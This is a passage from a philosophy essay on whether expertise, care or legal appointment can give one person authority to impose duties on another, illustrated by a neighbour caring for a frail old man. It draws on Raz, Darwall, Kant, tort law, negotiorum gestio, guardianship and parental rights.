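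Estlund has also said, in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), that the question is not rhetorical, because it sometimes has a satisfactory answer. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". Caplan would be right if those were the only two answers, but Estlund does not think that a majority has authority just because it is larger.

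Raz would deny that he commits the fallacy. Estlund says that some principle must connect expertise to authority, and Raz's normal justification thesis is such a principle. They disagree about whether it is true. Estlund thinks that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to all of them, except those whose views are crazy, vicious or otherwise disqualified, and that reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are. On his view, even if the pope knew God's will, it would not follow that Catholic doctrine could justify coercing atheists. Raz thinks that what someone has reason to do does not generally depend on what she believes, so a sound justification can apply to people who mistakenly reject it.

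Estlund does give accuracy a role. A jury's verdict binds the jailer partly because trials are fairly good at separating the guilty from the innocent, and it would not bind him if the court had tossed a coin. But he may not open the cell even when the jury is wrong and he knows it. On this view, a guardian appointed through a fair and reasonably reliable court procedure can have authority over the old man, while a wiser neighbour who was not appointed this way has none.

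### Knowing whom to follow

Raz added in 2006 that someone can be an authority only if her subjects can know that she meets the conditions. Otherwise, they could follow the right person only by luck. They need not investigate her, but a reasonable inquiry must be able to establish that she qualifies. The inquiry should be more thorough when more is at stake. Placani doubts that subjects can generally meet this requirement, for three reasons.

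One objection concerns the difference between believing something and accepting it as a basis for action. In an example of Michael Bratman's, someone believes that a tall ladder is stable but will not act on that belief until she has checked it. A scientist, on the other hand, can work with a theory without believing it. Placani argues that if the neighbour satisfies the normal justification thesis, the man has reason to act as if she had authority, but he may still lack reason to believe that she has it, and Raz requires belief. Raz could reply that, on his theory, having authority normally consists in being worth following in this way, so evidence of one is evidence of the other. Placani's objection has force only if legitimate authority is something more, which Darwall and Himma claim and Raz disputes.

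Her second reason seems harder to answer. The independence condition requires the man to compare the value of getting a decision right with the value of making it himself. Raz admitted that these may be incommensurate, in which case there may be no answer to whether the man is subject to authority. If the neighbour thinks he should move into a home, she may well be right that he would be safer there, but he cannot know whether this outweighs deciding for himself if there is no fact about which matters more.

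Placani also complains that Raz says little about what "right reason" is. The man cannot easily check whether the neighbour improves his decisions if they disagree about what a good decision is. She may consider a year without falls a success, while he may regret that he did no gardening. Placani adds that the pre-emption thesis discourages him from using the reasons he would need to check. This part of the objection seems weaker, because Raz allows people to think about a directive as long as they comply with it. The man could write down his own answer each time, follow hers, and see later who was right.

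Kirby also asks whether the man must believe that the neighbour qualifies, or whether it is enough that he could find out. Raz wrote that people who follow an authority still rely on themselves, because they use their own judgement to recognise it, which suggests that they must believe it is legitimate. But Raz also defended governments that promote good ways of life among citizens with false beliefs about what is good, and some of those citizens will not believe that the government is legitimate. Kirby thinks that Raz has to choose whether belief is necessary. If it is, the man can escape the neighbour's authority by wrongly taking her for a fool. If it is not, he can be subject to her authority even while he judges that he should ignore her.

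### When the subject cannot check

We assumed that the neighbour would be right in 90 of the hundred decisions. The man has no such figure. Someone would have to know the right answers to calculate it, and if the man knew them he would not need her.

He can still learn something from results. Suppose that 40 of the decisions turn out clearly right or wrong within a week, and that she gets 38 of those right. This is good evidence about the other 60 only if they are similar. The decisions he cannot check, such as whether to have an operation with uncertain benefits, may be the ones where she lacks the knowledge to judge or where her interests differ from his. Himma described an adviser so reliable that it would be rational to defer to her completely, and required her to be sincere as well as infallible. Counting correct decisions also ignores what is at stake, since an adviser could be right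 about 99 aches and then persuade him to sell his house for half its value.

The wider the gap in judgement between an adviser and her subject, the more he has to gain by deferring to her and the harder it is for him to find out whether he should. Raz's requirement implies that an adviser has no authority if her subjects cannot establish that her judgement is better than theirs, however good it is. A less able adviser with a record they can examine may have some authority. A subject might still have reason to gamble on the brilliant adviser, especially if he can reverse the decision later, but he would have no duty to do so.

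Other people can do some of the checking. A professional regulator can strike off bad nurses, and a second doctor can review a treatment. The man then needs grounds for trusting these checkers, which are easier to find if they work independently and have no reason to cover for each other. But they can vouch only for what they can check themselves. This limit would matter most with a superintelligent governor whose decisions no human could assess.

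### A duty owed to the person who knows better

Raz claimed that subjects not only do well to follow legitimate authorities but owe them a duty of obedience. He later wrote that the duties an authority creates are "in some sense" owed to it. Critics have long objected that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, and in 2006 Raz considered whether consent or membership of a community could supply one. *The Role of Authority* argues that being able to do what an authority does is not enough to make someone an authority, and that we should look instead at the roles people hold.

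To settle the dispute, we need to know whether a reason to follow someone can become a duty owed to her without any further fact about their relationship. We can test this by keeping the neighbour's competence the same and changing the relationship. Suppose the neighbour tells the daughter, who is not a nurse in this version, to change the dressing on her father's leg every second day. The neighbour is right, and the daughter has good evidence that she usually is. Nobody has put the neighbour in charge, the daughter has promised her nothing, and nobody else is relying on the schedule. The daughter changes the dressing every day anyway, and the ulcer heals more slowly.

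The father can complain that his daughter was careless with his leg. If the neighbour can also complain that the daughter wronged her by disobeying, better judgement was enough, and Raz is right. If she can't, we can add other facts one at a time. Perhaps the daughter had asked the neighbour to take charge of the dressings, or the surgery had given the neighbour the job. If the neighbour has a complaint of her own only when we add such a fact, that fact provides something her better judgement could not.

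If the daughter owed the duty to the neighbour, as she would if she had promised, the neighbour could presumably release her from it. But if the neighbour got tired of arguing and said, "Oh, do it however you like", the daughter would still have the same reason to leave the dressing alone until the second day.

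## Authority among equals

The old man is in a better position than the neighbour to complain about the dressing, although he knows less about ulcers. If his daughter is careless with his leg, he can tell her to stop, resent it if she carries on, and forgive her afterwards. Stephen Darwall, whose pension example challenged Raz's account, thinks that practical authority always depends on a relation of this kind, in which one person can make demands of another and hold her accountable for meeting them.

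### Getting off someone's foot

Suppose a man on a bus is standing on your foot. You could tell him that it hurts, which would give him a reason to move, just as he would have a reason to lift a suitcase off a stranger's foot. You could also demand that he move. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) explains that a valid demand gives him what Darwall calls a "second-personal" reason. When you make the demand, you presuppose that you have the authority to make it and that he can recognise it as valid and act on it. You also treat him as someone who can answer back, because a person who can recognise a valid demand can contest an invalid one. Blame likewise makes sense only if the person blamed can understand the charge.

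Darwall thinks you have special standing to make this demand because the foot is yours. Other passengers can also tell the man to get off your foot, as members of a moral community who hold one another to its requirements. "Standing" here means being entitled to demand that someone do his duty and to blame him if he doesn't, which is narrower than being entitled to give him a new duty.

In Darwall's theory, authority, valid demands, the reasons they give and accountability all imply one another, and he wrote that "there is no way to break into this circle from outside it". So neither expertise alone nor the good results of obeying someone can give that person authority. A person can also have authority without getting her way. On the view that standing is a social fact, the slave's only objection to his master was that the practice was bad. Darwall can say that the slave has a valid claim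 against his master, even if nobody in their society would listen to it.

The circle also makes the theory hard to apply. If we ask whether the neighbour has authority over the dressings, Darwall's answer is that she does if she can rightly hold the daughter accountable for following her instructions, which is nearly the same question. Raz had a different objection that matters more for conferral. He thought Darwall was discussing when people may demand that others perform existing duties, whereas Raz wanted to explain how someone can impose new ones. The man on the bus had a duty to get off your foot before you said anything. Similarly, the neighbour may be entitled, as anyone is, to tell the daughter not to neglect her father, but it does not follow that the neighbour can make it the daughter's duty to change the dressing on Thursday.

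Star and Delmas doubt that authority has to involve accountability. Darwall imagined an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. The owner may do better by treating the recording as an order, but Darwall denied that the clock had any authority over him, and thought the same of a person hired to stand by the bed instead. Star and Delmas reply that a life coach hired to improve a client's discipline does have authority over when the client gets up. They suspect that people agree with Darwall mainly because we rarely know what is best for another adult. If a teacher did know, and her student had good grounds for believing this, they think her directives would be authoritative. They are inclined to say the same even of the alarm clock.

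One might object that the coach's authority comes from his contract. Star and Delmas consider a stranger who has gathered information about you as accurate as the coach's and gives you a directive that could change your life. They agree that he has no authority, but they think this is because you have no good grounds to trust him, not because he lacks a contract. Suppose you check his information about you and his record, and find both excellent. You would now be foolish to ignore him, but you could still ask what business it was of his, and he would have no good answer. Star and Delmas allow that a client who disobeys his coach may be imprudent without being to blame. They use "authority" for whatever a person ought to follow in deciding what to do, and in that sense they may well be right about the coach. But someone who ignores a conferred duty without an excuse is at fault, and their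 cases don't show that knowing best can create such a duty.

### What a commander has to justify

In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, Adams builds on Raz's theory and tries to describe the relationship between commander and subject without relying on Darwall's wider moral theory. Raz asked when it makes sense for a subject to defer. Adams argues that the person who demands deference also needs a justification. Strangers sometimes tell smokers to stop smoking, and a common response is "Just who do you think you are?" The smoker may know that he ought to stop, but he takes offence because the stranger has claimed to be above him in deciding how he should respond to his own reasons.

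A command also requires the subject to make himself vulnerable. Kant took his daily walk so regularly that his neighbours may have arranged their routines around it. He did them no wrong if he stayed in one day, because he didn't know that they relied on him. But if he had demanded that they rely on his walks, they could have felt betrayed when he stayed in. Someone who gives an order makes the same kind of demand, knowing that it will expose the subject to her mistakes.

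Adams sets four conditions that are each necessary for authority and together sufficient. Suppose you and a friend who is a doctor are hiking far from any phone signal and find some critically injured hikers. Under the duty condition, your friend can have authority over you only if you already have a duty weighty enough to defeat your right to make your own decisions, as your duty to help the injured is. Under the precedence condition, you must be more likely to fulfil this duty by following her commands than by following your own judgement. This is roughly Raz's normal justification thesis, and your friend would fail it if she knew as little medicine as you. Under the acceptance condition, she must understand that she has authority and accept the responsibility that comes with it. Under the trustworthiness condition, she must be competent and committed to the right reasons, and the more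 vulnerable you become by deferring, the more trustworthy she has to be. A doctor who mainly wanted to study hiking injuries would fail this condition, so you would be right to check what she said before relying on it, though you might still learn something from it.

The duty condition is a large change from Raz's account. Under this condition, a cookery teacher has no authority over her students, however much better they would cook by obeying her, because they have no duty to cook well. Consent also has a larger role, since people can create the necessary duty by agreeing to something, as employees do. This fits the example of the old man, whose lunch nobody else could decide until he agreed.

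The dressing on his leg is a harder case for Adams. The daughter already has a duty to look after it properly, the neighbour knows more about ulcers, and we can suppose that the neighbour is trustworthy and takes the responsibility seriously. The neighbour then seems to meet all four conditions, although nobody has put her in charge. Adams could answer that the duty is not weighty enough to defeat the daughter's right to decide how to fulfil it, since nobody's life depends on the dressing. But if the ulcer became dangerous, the retired nurse across the road would meet the conditions too, just as a second doctor would on the hike. The precedence condition therefore has the same problem with rivals as Raz's thesis. Adams also denies that a subject necessarily owes deference to the person in charge, so even if the neighbour had authority over the dressing, she might have no complaint of her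 own when the daughter ignored her.

The acceptance condition may seem to be a requirement for commanding well rather than for having the authority to command at all. Adams replies that parents' powers over their children also depend on accepting a duty of care, and that parents who abuse a child lose those powers. The comparison helps, but other people can often tell when a parent is abusive, whereas you may be unable to tell whether a doctor shouting instructions in the dark has understood what she is asking of you. With an institution, there is more to inspect. Adams applies the conditions to the institution as a whole, so an individual clerk need not be trustworthy if the rules, the public reasons and the checks on officials make the system trustworthy.

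### Answering for what people do on your orders

Owens and Adams agree that whoever gives an order takes on responsibility for what follows. Owens thinks a binding order moves responsibility for confiscating a car from the soldier to his officer. In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, he contrasts this with a request. If the officer only asks for the car, the soldier may feel torn between the army's needs and the owner's rights, and if he takes it, both men are responsible. An order may come as a relief, because the decision is no longer his. James, who leaves his family for the day to help Tom move house, gets no such relief, because he has to answer to his family himself even if loyalty obliged him to help.

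Owens concludes that the officer assumes responsibility for what the soldier does by declaring it the soldier's duty, and rejects the view that the order only gives the soldier a justification or an excuse. Tom's request may justify James's absence, but James still has to give the justification. An excuse can shift responsibility, as when a gunman frightens a bank clerk into injuring a colleague, but a conscientious soldier obeys because he thinks he has a duty to, not because he is terrified. A promise could not shift responsibility in this way, or anyone could escape blame for going somewhere by first promising to go.

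A chauffeur differs from a taxi driver in the same way. The taxi driver agrees to a journey and is responsible for making it, whereas the chauffeur has to accept new instructions on the way, and his employer takes responsibility for his following them. In *Authority and Agreement*, Owens lists taking this responsibility as one of three aspects of an employer's authority, along with the power to command and the entitlement to enforce those commands.

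Adams makes a weaker claim, that the commander can become responsible without the subject becoming any less so. This avoids the objection that nobody can remove another person's blame by declaration, but commanders would still take on demanding obligations. If the neighbour ordered the daughter to stay away and the father felt abandoned, the neighbour would have to explain herself to him as well as to the daughter. She ought to have found out beforehand what the visits meant to him. She would have to be available to hear his complaint and able to answer it, which is an obvious difficulty for an AI system. She also could not say afterwards that she had only been making a suggestion. Owens notes that employers, teachers and hosts often leave it unclear whether they are asking or ordering. They may then be obeyed while the other person takes the blame.

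However, willingness to answer for an order does not make it binding. The neighbour could say "On my head be it" and mean it, and the daughter would still be free to visit. On Owens's account, responsibility passes to the commander only if the order already binds, so the commander cannot make it binding by taking responsibility.

### Kant on binding everyone else

Adams treats equality as the normal relation between people, and authority as an exception that needs special justification. Kant set a stricter limit, writing in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that "a unilateral will cannot put others under an obligation they would not otherwise have" (quoted in van der Vossen, *Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation*).

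Kant discussed how anyone comes to own something in the first place. Suppose nobody owns a certain field and anyone may walk across it, until a woman fences it and declares it hers. If she succeeds, everyone else in the world now has a duty to keep off, though none of them had any part in the decision. *Original Acquisition and Unilateralism* (2015) describes the worry as one about equal freedom, because a rule that let her do this would seem to favour her freedom over everyone else's. Kant did not see the same problem in physically holding things. Anyone who snatches an apple from your hand interferes with your body, which they already had a duty not to do. Ownership goes further, because the woman's field is supposed to stay hers while she is away.

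The seventeenth-century German jurist Samuel Pufendorf thought that people could acquire things in this way only if everyone else consented. As van der Vossen reads him, Kant thought that even consent would not be enough outside a state, because people can fully own things only under public laws that unite the wills of all. Until such laws exist, their rights are provisional. Ripstein (2009), in *Force and Freedom*, extends the problem to law itself. Somebody has to make, apply and enforce each law, and whoever does so makes choices that bind others. Kant's answer, roughly, is that officials can do this only because they act for everyone and not just for themselves.

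This explains the difference between the neighbour and a guardian quite well. A judge who appoints a guardian acts on behalf of a public that includes the old man and his daughter, whereas the neighbour acts only on her own will. Giving the old man equal power over the neighbour's lunch would not help, because each would then be at the other's mercy. The united will is the weak point, because the daughter may have voted against the party that passed the guardianship law, and a consent theorist will say that attributing a will to her is not the same as getting her agreement.

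Equals may sometimes need an official for a more modest reason. Owens (2026), in *Liberty, Equality, Authority*, imagines two landowners who disagree about where their boundary lies. Each tries to convince the other that she is right, but neither claims that the other must accept her view because she says so. Even if one resorts to force, she claims to be defending her land, not to be in charge of the other landowner. A judge does claim to bind them both, even when the judge is mistaken and one of them knows it. Owens thinks the judge takes away some of their liberty, which he understands as being permitted to act on what they know their own rights and duties to be. The neighbour and the daughter can argue about the dressing as the landowners do about the boundary, but neither can settle the argument by announcing that it is over.

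### Growing hair and fencing fields

One objection to Kant is that people constantly change one another's duties without asking. When parents have a child, everyone else gains a duty not to harm that child. In an example from van der Vossen, Andy stops shaving his head and lets his hair grow, which gives Beth a duty not to touch it. It would be absurd to say that this makes Andy her ruler.

Van der Vossen calls this duty-alteration, because Beth already had a duty not to touch Andy without permission, and he has only changed a fact to which that duty applies. If Andy had once given Beth permission and now withdraws it, he reactivates a duty she had before. Duty-creation would mean giving Beth an entirely new duty just because he wants her to have it, such as a duty to read his papers or meet him for coffee tomorrow. Van der Vossen agrees with the Kantians that equals cannot do this.

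Van der Vossen argues, however, that fencing a field is like growing hair. Everyone already has a conditional duty to respect other people's ownership of whatever they properly appropriate, as long as the owners leave others able to acquire property too. The woman merely meets the condition by fencing the field. He defends the conditional duty by appealing to people's interests. They need food and shelter, and their projects depend on controlling materials, tools or savings. If they had to wait for everyone's consent, they would starve, and if they had to wait for a legitimate state, people in failed states would have no valid claim to their own crops.

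Spafford (2020), in *Does Initial Appropriation Create New Obligations?*, rejects the comparison with hair. He argues that Beth was never allowed to touch Andy's hair, even while he was bald and she could not have touched it, because morality can forbid the impossible. By contrast, she was allowed to cross the field until the woman fenced it. He therefore thinks the moral equality argument should rule out the power to impose new requirements of this kind.

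This is a good objection to the comparison, but the principle seems to rule out too much. If Andy withdraws his permission, Beth's touch goes from acceptable to wrong, and nobody thinks this power makes him her superior. The principle would need an exception for withdrawn consent.

The conditional duty has its own problem, because almost any claim to authority can be put in a similar form. A supporter of the neighbour could say that everyone has a conditional duty to obey whoever takes charge of a frail person, and that the neighbour has merely met the condition. Van der Vossen accepts that one could in principle describe a right to rule this way, but replies that everyone can own property at the same time, whereas on standard views not everyone can hold political authority at the same time. But everyone could have the power to give one stranger one order a year, which would hardly be compatible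 with equality. His argument from interests is stronger, and anyone who proposes another power would have to make a similar case for it.

We can tell which of these cases are conferrals by asking whether the duty depends on someone communicating an intention to create it. Andy's hair has its effect whether or not he tells anyone, and a child born in secret has the same claim not to be harmed as any other child. These changes in circumstances trigger, in Enoch's sense, duties people already had. Owens draws the same distinction with the example of moving across a room, which changes where other people may walk, usually whether or not the person moving intends this. When Andy withdraws permission, however, he changes Beth's duties by saying so, and he does not need her agreement. Buying a house is also different, because strangers who needed the seller's permission to come in now need the buyer's,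 and the buyer aims to bring about this change.

People do sometimes bind others by declaration without their agreement, although growing hair and having children are not examples. Normally, what they are dealing with is already theirs to control, or its owner has handed it over to them. A Kantian can add that Andy restores a duty that his permission had suspended, so Beth has no obligation that she "would not otherwise have". Owens points out that one can similarly say that a sale changes the focus of existing duties without creating new ones. First acquisition is harder to defend in either way. If the woman acquires the field by declaring it hers, she takes away a permission that everyone had, and the field was not hers until she spoke. If she acquires it by fencing or ploughing it, she has not conferred anything by declaration, but we still need a reason why her work should bind anyone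 else.

The old man, unlike the neighbour, can therefore give his daughter a duty to stay out of his house on Tuesdays by telling her not to come, even if she never agreed to this and thinks he is being silly. Owens would not count this as a command in his sense, because an owner who keeps someone out does not take on responsibility for what she does in complying. The neighbour has the same power over her own house, and can tell the daughter not to ring her doorbell before nine.

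## Taking charge of someone who needs care

Suppose the neighbour stops making announcements and just helps. For a month she cooks the man's lunch, sorts his tablets and walks him to the surgery, and he and his daughter come to rely on her. She now has a duty of some kind, since it would be wrong to stop tomorrow without telling anyone. It is less obvious whether she has also gained any authority over him.

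Having a say over someone can mean several things. The neighbour might have permission to do things to the man that would otherwise wrong him, such as undressing him for a bath. She might have the power to decide for him, the way a guardian can consent to an operation on someone's behalf. Or she might have practical authority over him, so that he has a duty to do as she tells him.

The main positions disagree about this case. A consent theorist thinks the neighbour has bound only herself unless the man agreed to more. On Raz's view, she may have authority over the tablets if he would manage them better by following her directions. Someone who bases standing on recognition asks whether people treat her as in charge, and a Kantian asks whether she acts for the public or only for herself. Legal rules cannot settle which position is morally right, but judges have decided many cases in which someone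 took charge of another person without asking anybody first.

### Duties that come from helping

American common law does not generally require people to help strangers, but someone who starts to help can acquire a duty by doing so. The usual statement of the rule is section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1965. It covers anyone who undertakes, paid or unpaid, to provide a service that she should recognise as necessary for another person's protection. She is liable for physical harm that results from her carelessness if it increased the risk or if the other person was harmed because he relied on her.

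Section 324 covers someone who has no duty to help but takes charge of a person too helpless to look after himself. She must take reasonable care of him while he is in her charge. She may stop, but she is liable if stopping leaves him worse off than when she took charge and he is injured as a result.

A person can take on a duty of care by giving only a little help, as in a 1970s Michigan case excerpted in *The Duty Problem*. Some boys beat up a teenager, Farwell. His friend Siegrist put ice on his head, drove him around for a couple of hours and left him asleep in the car outside his grandparents' house. Farwell died a few days later. An appeal court held that Siegrist had never taken on a duty to get help, but the state's Supreme Court disagreed. It relied on the principle that anyone who tries to help and takes control of the situation has voluntarily entered a relationship that carries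 responsibility.

Making the decisions on an outing is not enough to put one person in charge of another. In *Carson v. Adgar* (1997), a South Carolina case, a landscaper took his friend and employee Kevin out fishing and drinking. The landscaper drove and mostly chose where they went. Late that night Kevin, drunk and angry about not getting more beer, got out of the car beside a dark highway. The landscaper drove off for a mile or so to let him cool down, and a truck killed Kevin before the landscaper returned. The judges held that the landscaper had not taken charge of Kevin, because he had neither assumed an obligation nor intended to provide a service for Kevin's benefit, and had only "directed the social occasion". They contrasted him with an Arizona golfer who had a duty because he told golf course staff that he would drive his drunk companion home after they had taken the man's car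 keys.

In these two cases, the duty to care for someone was separate from the power to decide for him. Kevin's friend more or less ran the evening but owed him no special care. The golfer owed his companion care but could not have ordered him into the car.

The Kansas Supreme Court set another limit in *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream & Dairy Stores*. Staff at an ice cream shop told two customers to leave during a tornado warning, and the tornado threw a truck into their car on the way home. The shop had an emergency plan to shelter people in its milk room if someone sighted a tornado or the sirens sounded. The customers argued that this plan was an undertaking to protect them. The court disagreed, partly because they had not relied on the staff to keep them safe on the drive home. It distinguished an earlier case in which a doctor had offered to tell the coroner that a mother wanted only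 a limited autopsy on her son, but failed to do so. The mother could have prevented the full autopsy herself if she had not relied on the doctor.

These duties arise easily because the helper has usually led the other person to feel safe or to turn down other help. The Kansas Supreme Court quoted the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote that "the hand once set to a task may not always be withdrawn with impunity". The neighbour need not have intended to bind herself, so her duty may be triggered, in Enoch's sense, rather than conferred. If she did intend it, she gave up only her own freedom to spend her mornings elsewhere.

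Neither section of the Restatement gives the helper any power over the person she helps. This alone proves little, since both sections are about who pays for injuries. But a rule that gave her such a power would be strange, because anyone could then gain control over a helpless person by picking him up.

### Managing someone's affairs without being asked

Suppose the man is in hospital after a fall, nobody can reach him, and a pipe bursts in his kitchen. The neighbour calls and pays a plumber. Legal systems descended from Roman law call this *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another's affairs without a mandate. Under the Louisiana Civil Code's *Art. 2292. Management of affairs; definition* (2025), it applies when someone without authority acts to protect another person's interests, reasonably believing that the other person would approve if he knew the circumstances.

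*The Good Samaritans of Oil and Gas* describes a dispute in which an oil and gas company tried to use the doctrine to deduct costs from what it paid landowners. The Louisiana Supreme Court held that the doctrine did not apply, because it covers only people who manage another person's affairs "without authority". So the law imposes duties on the neighbour while assuming she has no authority to run the man's household.

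The German Civil Code's *Title 13. Agency without specific authorisation* requires her to act in his interests, taking account of his actual or presumed wishes. She therefore cannot replace his old taps with better ones just because a sensible person would. The Louisiana Civil Code's *Art. 2294. Duties of the manager; notice to the owner* (2011) requires her, when circumstances warrant, to tell him that she has stepped in and to wait for his directions unless there is immediate danger. She must also act with the care of a prudent manager. In French law, she must carry on until he can take over, so she cannot walk away while the plumber is halfway through the job and the water is off.

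In return, she can recover her necessary and useful expenses, though usually not a wage. She can recover them even if her help does no lasting good. The Roman jurist Ulpian thought that someone who sensibly propped up another man's building could recover the cost even if the building later burned down.

Once the man can be asked, his answer normally decides whether she continues. Under the German Civil Code, if she acts against his real or presumed will and should have realised this, she must compensate him for any resulting damage, even if she did the work carefully. There are narrow exceptions, such as when she pays maintenance he legally owes. She can acquire duties to him more easily than claims against him. According to *Negotiorum Gestio in Civil Law*, an intervener who does not meet the conditions for recovering her expenses may still owe the man all the duties of a manager, and can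 then claim only under the rules on unjustified benefits, if at all.

Still, the neighbour has done more than bind herself, because the man now owes her the price of a plumber and never agreed to pay it. A consent theorist can't explain this debt just by saying that he would have agreed, since nobody owes money for a house merely because he would gladly have bought it. The plumber's case seems to differ because nobody could ask the man and his kitchen was filling with water. His debt also doesn't depend on her communicating an intention to create it. She has a power in Hohfeld's broad sense, but she can't decide how much he owes, and declaring that he owed her for a plumber she never called would have no effect.

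### When someone else gets to decide

Emergencies permit much more than mending pipes. If the neighbour finds the man unconscious, she may cut open his shirt, and a surgeon may operate on his chest. In the 1989 House of Lords case *In re F*, Lord Goff explained this by necessity. It must be impracticable to communicate with the person being helped, and the helper must do what a reasonable person would do in his best interests. Necessity does not justify "officious intervention", he said, so the helper must give way if a more appropriate person is available and willing to act, and must not act against the known wishes of someone capable of forming them rationally.

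Giving way to a more appropriate person helps with the problem of rivals that Raz's theory faced. Only one of two retired nurses need be in charge, and neither need be once the paramedics arrive. Lord Goff's test is also about permission. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which now covers most such cases in England and Wales, treats a carer who meets its conditions roughly as though the person being cared for had been able to consent and had done so. The neighbour can therefore wash him without committing a battery, but she gains no general power to make arrangements that bind others.

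Sometimes the person who needs care will have decided beforehand what may be done. In *Malette v. Shulman*, decided by the Ontario Court of Appeal in 1990, a doctor gave a blood transfusion to an unconscious woman who was carrying a card that refused one on religious grounds. He probably saved her life, but the court upheld an award of $20,000 against him for battery. She had used her own power to refuse, without giving anyone else a say, and her refusal still counted when she could no longer repeat it.

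He could also have appointed someone to decide for him. At common law, an ordinary power of attorney lapses when the person who gave it loses capacity, which is when he needs it most. Legislatures have therefore created lasting or durable powers that continue after he loses capacity. The holder has the power to decide for him because he gave it to her, so a consent theorist can easily accept this arrangement.

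If he appointed nobody and cannot do so now, a court can appoint a guardian. In the United States, the court must normally give him notice and a hearing, often with a lawyer, and most states require clear and convincing evidence that he cannot manage. Many also require the judge to consider less restrictive help first. The guardian reports to the court, which can remove her. Under the Mental Capacity Act, courts in England and Wales should prefer making a single decision themselves to appointing a "deputy", the usual term there for a guardian. Any appointment should be as narrow and short as is reasonably practicable, and the deputy has no power over decisions he can make himself.

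She also cannot have the power to stop a named person from seeing him, which the Act leaves to the court. A model American statute of 2017 lets a guardian keep a relative away without a court order, but only if she has good cause to expect significant harm, and for no more than seven business days. So even if a judge had appointed the neighbour, she would probably not have the power to limit the daughter's visits to Sundays.

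Some people think these safeguards do not go far enough. In 2014 the United Nations committee on the rights of disabled people called on states to replace guardianship with supported decision-making, in which helpers explain options and communicate a person's choices instead of choosing for them. This is a good objection to guardians who take over everything because someone can no longer handle a bank account, but it is less helpful for a man in a coma. The committee says that others should follow the best interpretation of his will and preferences in such a case, but someone must still be entitled to make that interpretation.

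Guardianship is also hard to explain by a single source of standing. Neither consent nor wisdom explains it, since the person placed under guardianship has not agreed and the judge need not choose the wisest person in town. The Kantian account explains it better, because the guardian answers to a public procedure, but it doesn't determine whom the judge should choose.

### Parents

Most parents take their baby home and start deciding what she eats, where she lives and who may hold her, without a judge appointing them. On one common account, they owe her care because they caused her to exist. Kant argued that parents have brought a person into the world without her consent, and must therefore make her content with her condition as far as they can. Someone who knocks a stranger into a river has a similar duty to pull him out. This account also explains why a father who never wanted a child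 can still owe her something.

It is hard to define "causing a child to exist" so that it picks out the right people. A fertility doctor plays a part as well as the parents, and so might grandparents who pressed their son for years to have children. David Archard has argued that those who cause a child to exist must make sure that somebody raises her, which they can do by giving her to good adoptive parents. On his view, the further responsibilities of a parent belong to whoever takes on raising her.

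The causal account has more trouble explaining parents' authority. A driver who injures a pedestrian may owe him years of care but does not get to choose his religion or his friends. Locke argued that parents' power comes from their duty to look after their children, which they could hardly do without making decisions for them. He accepted that a foster-father who takes in an abandoned child has the same power. His argument explains why whoever is raising a child needs some authority, but it does not settle who should be raising her.

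In "The Best Available Parent" (2021), Anca Gheaus argues that it is wrong to sacrifice a child's interests to satisfy an adult's interest in being a parent, however strong that interest is, and so the moral right to raise a child should go to whoever would serve the child's interests best. Most philosophers who write about this, including Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, also give weight to what adults gain from parenthood, so they can say that a good enough parent keeps the right to raise her child even if someone else would do slightly better.

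Suppose the mother would be an adequate parent, but the midwife would be a somewhat better one. A causal theorist will say the baby should go home with her mother. Gheaus's principle seems to favour the midwife, which critics will find alarming. She limits this result by arguing that a woman and her baby usually already have a relationship at birth that deserves protection. She also denies that parents may exclude others from associating with their child, so the midwife might have a place in the child's life without replacing the mother.

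Gheaus is surely right that nobody should hold power over an incapable adult because she enjoys it. The neighbour's telling the judge that becoming a guardian would give her life meaning would count for very little. Whether children are different depends on whether the good of parenthood can justify making a child even slightly worse off. Someone who doubts that it can might still worry about letting officials rank parents, since the officials' mistakes would be terrible for children too. Gheaus's principle concerns who has the moral right to raise a child, and a midwife would not be entitled to take the baby just because she thought she qualified.

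### Power held for someone else's benefit

In *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011), the Canadian legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent offers one account that would cover parents, guardians and governments. He starts from fiduciaries, people such as trustees who hold power over someone else's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Typically, the fiduciary has discretion and the beneficiary is vulnerable, because he is unable or not allowed to exercise the power himself.

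Fox-Decent builds on Kant's discussion of parents. A child is a person with a claim to equal freedom, so her parents may not use their power over her for their own purposes. But she cannot consent to that power or do without it. The law therefore authorises parents to act for her, on condition that they use their power only on her behalf. It treats parents as if the child had entrusted them with this power, although she did not. Fox-Decent thinks states have authority over their subjects for a similar reason, since private people cannot make and enforce law for one another as equals. The state therefore does not need everyone's consent, but it must treat its subjects fairly and may not rule for its own benefit.

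On this account, if the man cannot look after himself and the neighbour takes charge of him, that one relationship might give her both a duty and a say. This is an attractive picture of a good carer, but the usual legal rules seem to impose a fiduciary's duties on people who have no right to the position. If someone meddles with a trust without having been appointed, English courts can hold him to a trustee's duties as a *trustee de son tort*, a trustee by his own wrong. He must account for the money, but this does not entitle him to go on managing it.

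A kidnapper likewise has great discretion over a very vulnerable person. He must feed her, but he has no authority to set her bedtime, and his most urgent duty is to let her go. Fox-Decent can reply that no legal order that respected the victim's equal freedom could authorise the kidnapper's power. That seems right, but it implies that legal authorisation turns power into authority, while the fiduciary duty limits how the holder may use it.

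### What a role adds

People often explain the duties of parents, guardians and daughters by naming their roles. The philosopher Michael Hardimon defined a role obligation in 1994 as a moral requirement attached to an institutional role. In his definition, which Simmons quotes, the role's function determines what the occupant must do, and the obligation gets its force from the role. "Institutional" here covers sisters as well as bus drivers.

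Hardimon argued against what he called the standard view, on which people acquire role obligations by signing on for a role, and obligations in roles they never signed on for are very doubtful. Collins notes in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations* that Hardimon considered roles in civil society essentially voluntary and roles in the family and the state essentially not. Hardimon thought an unchosen role could bind someone if it was "reflectively acceptable", meaning roughly that she would judge on reflection that people ought to occupy it. Simmons replied in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996) that a version of the standard view is standard because it is true. Simmons could say that the old man's daughter owes him care out of gratitude or because she let him count on her, and that being his daughter adds nothing. But many people think she would owe him something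 that the neighbour does not, even if he had been equally kind to both.

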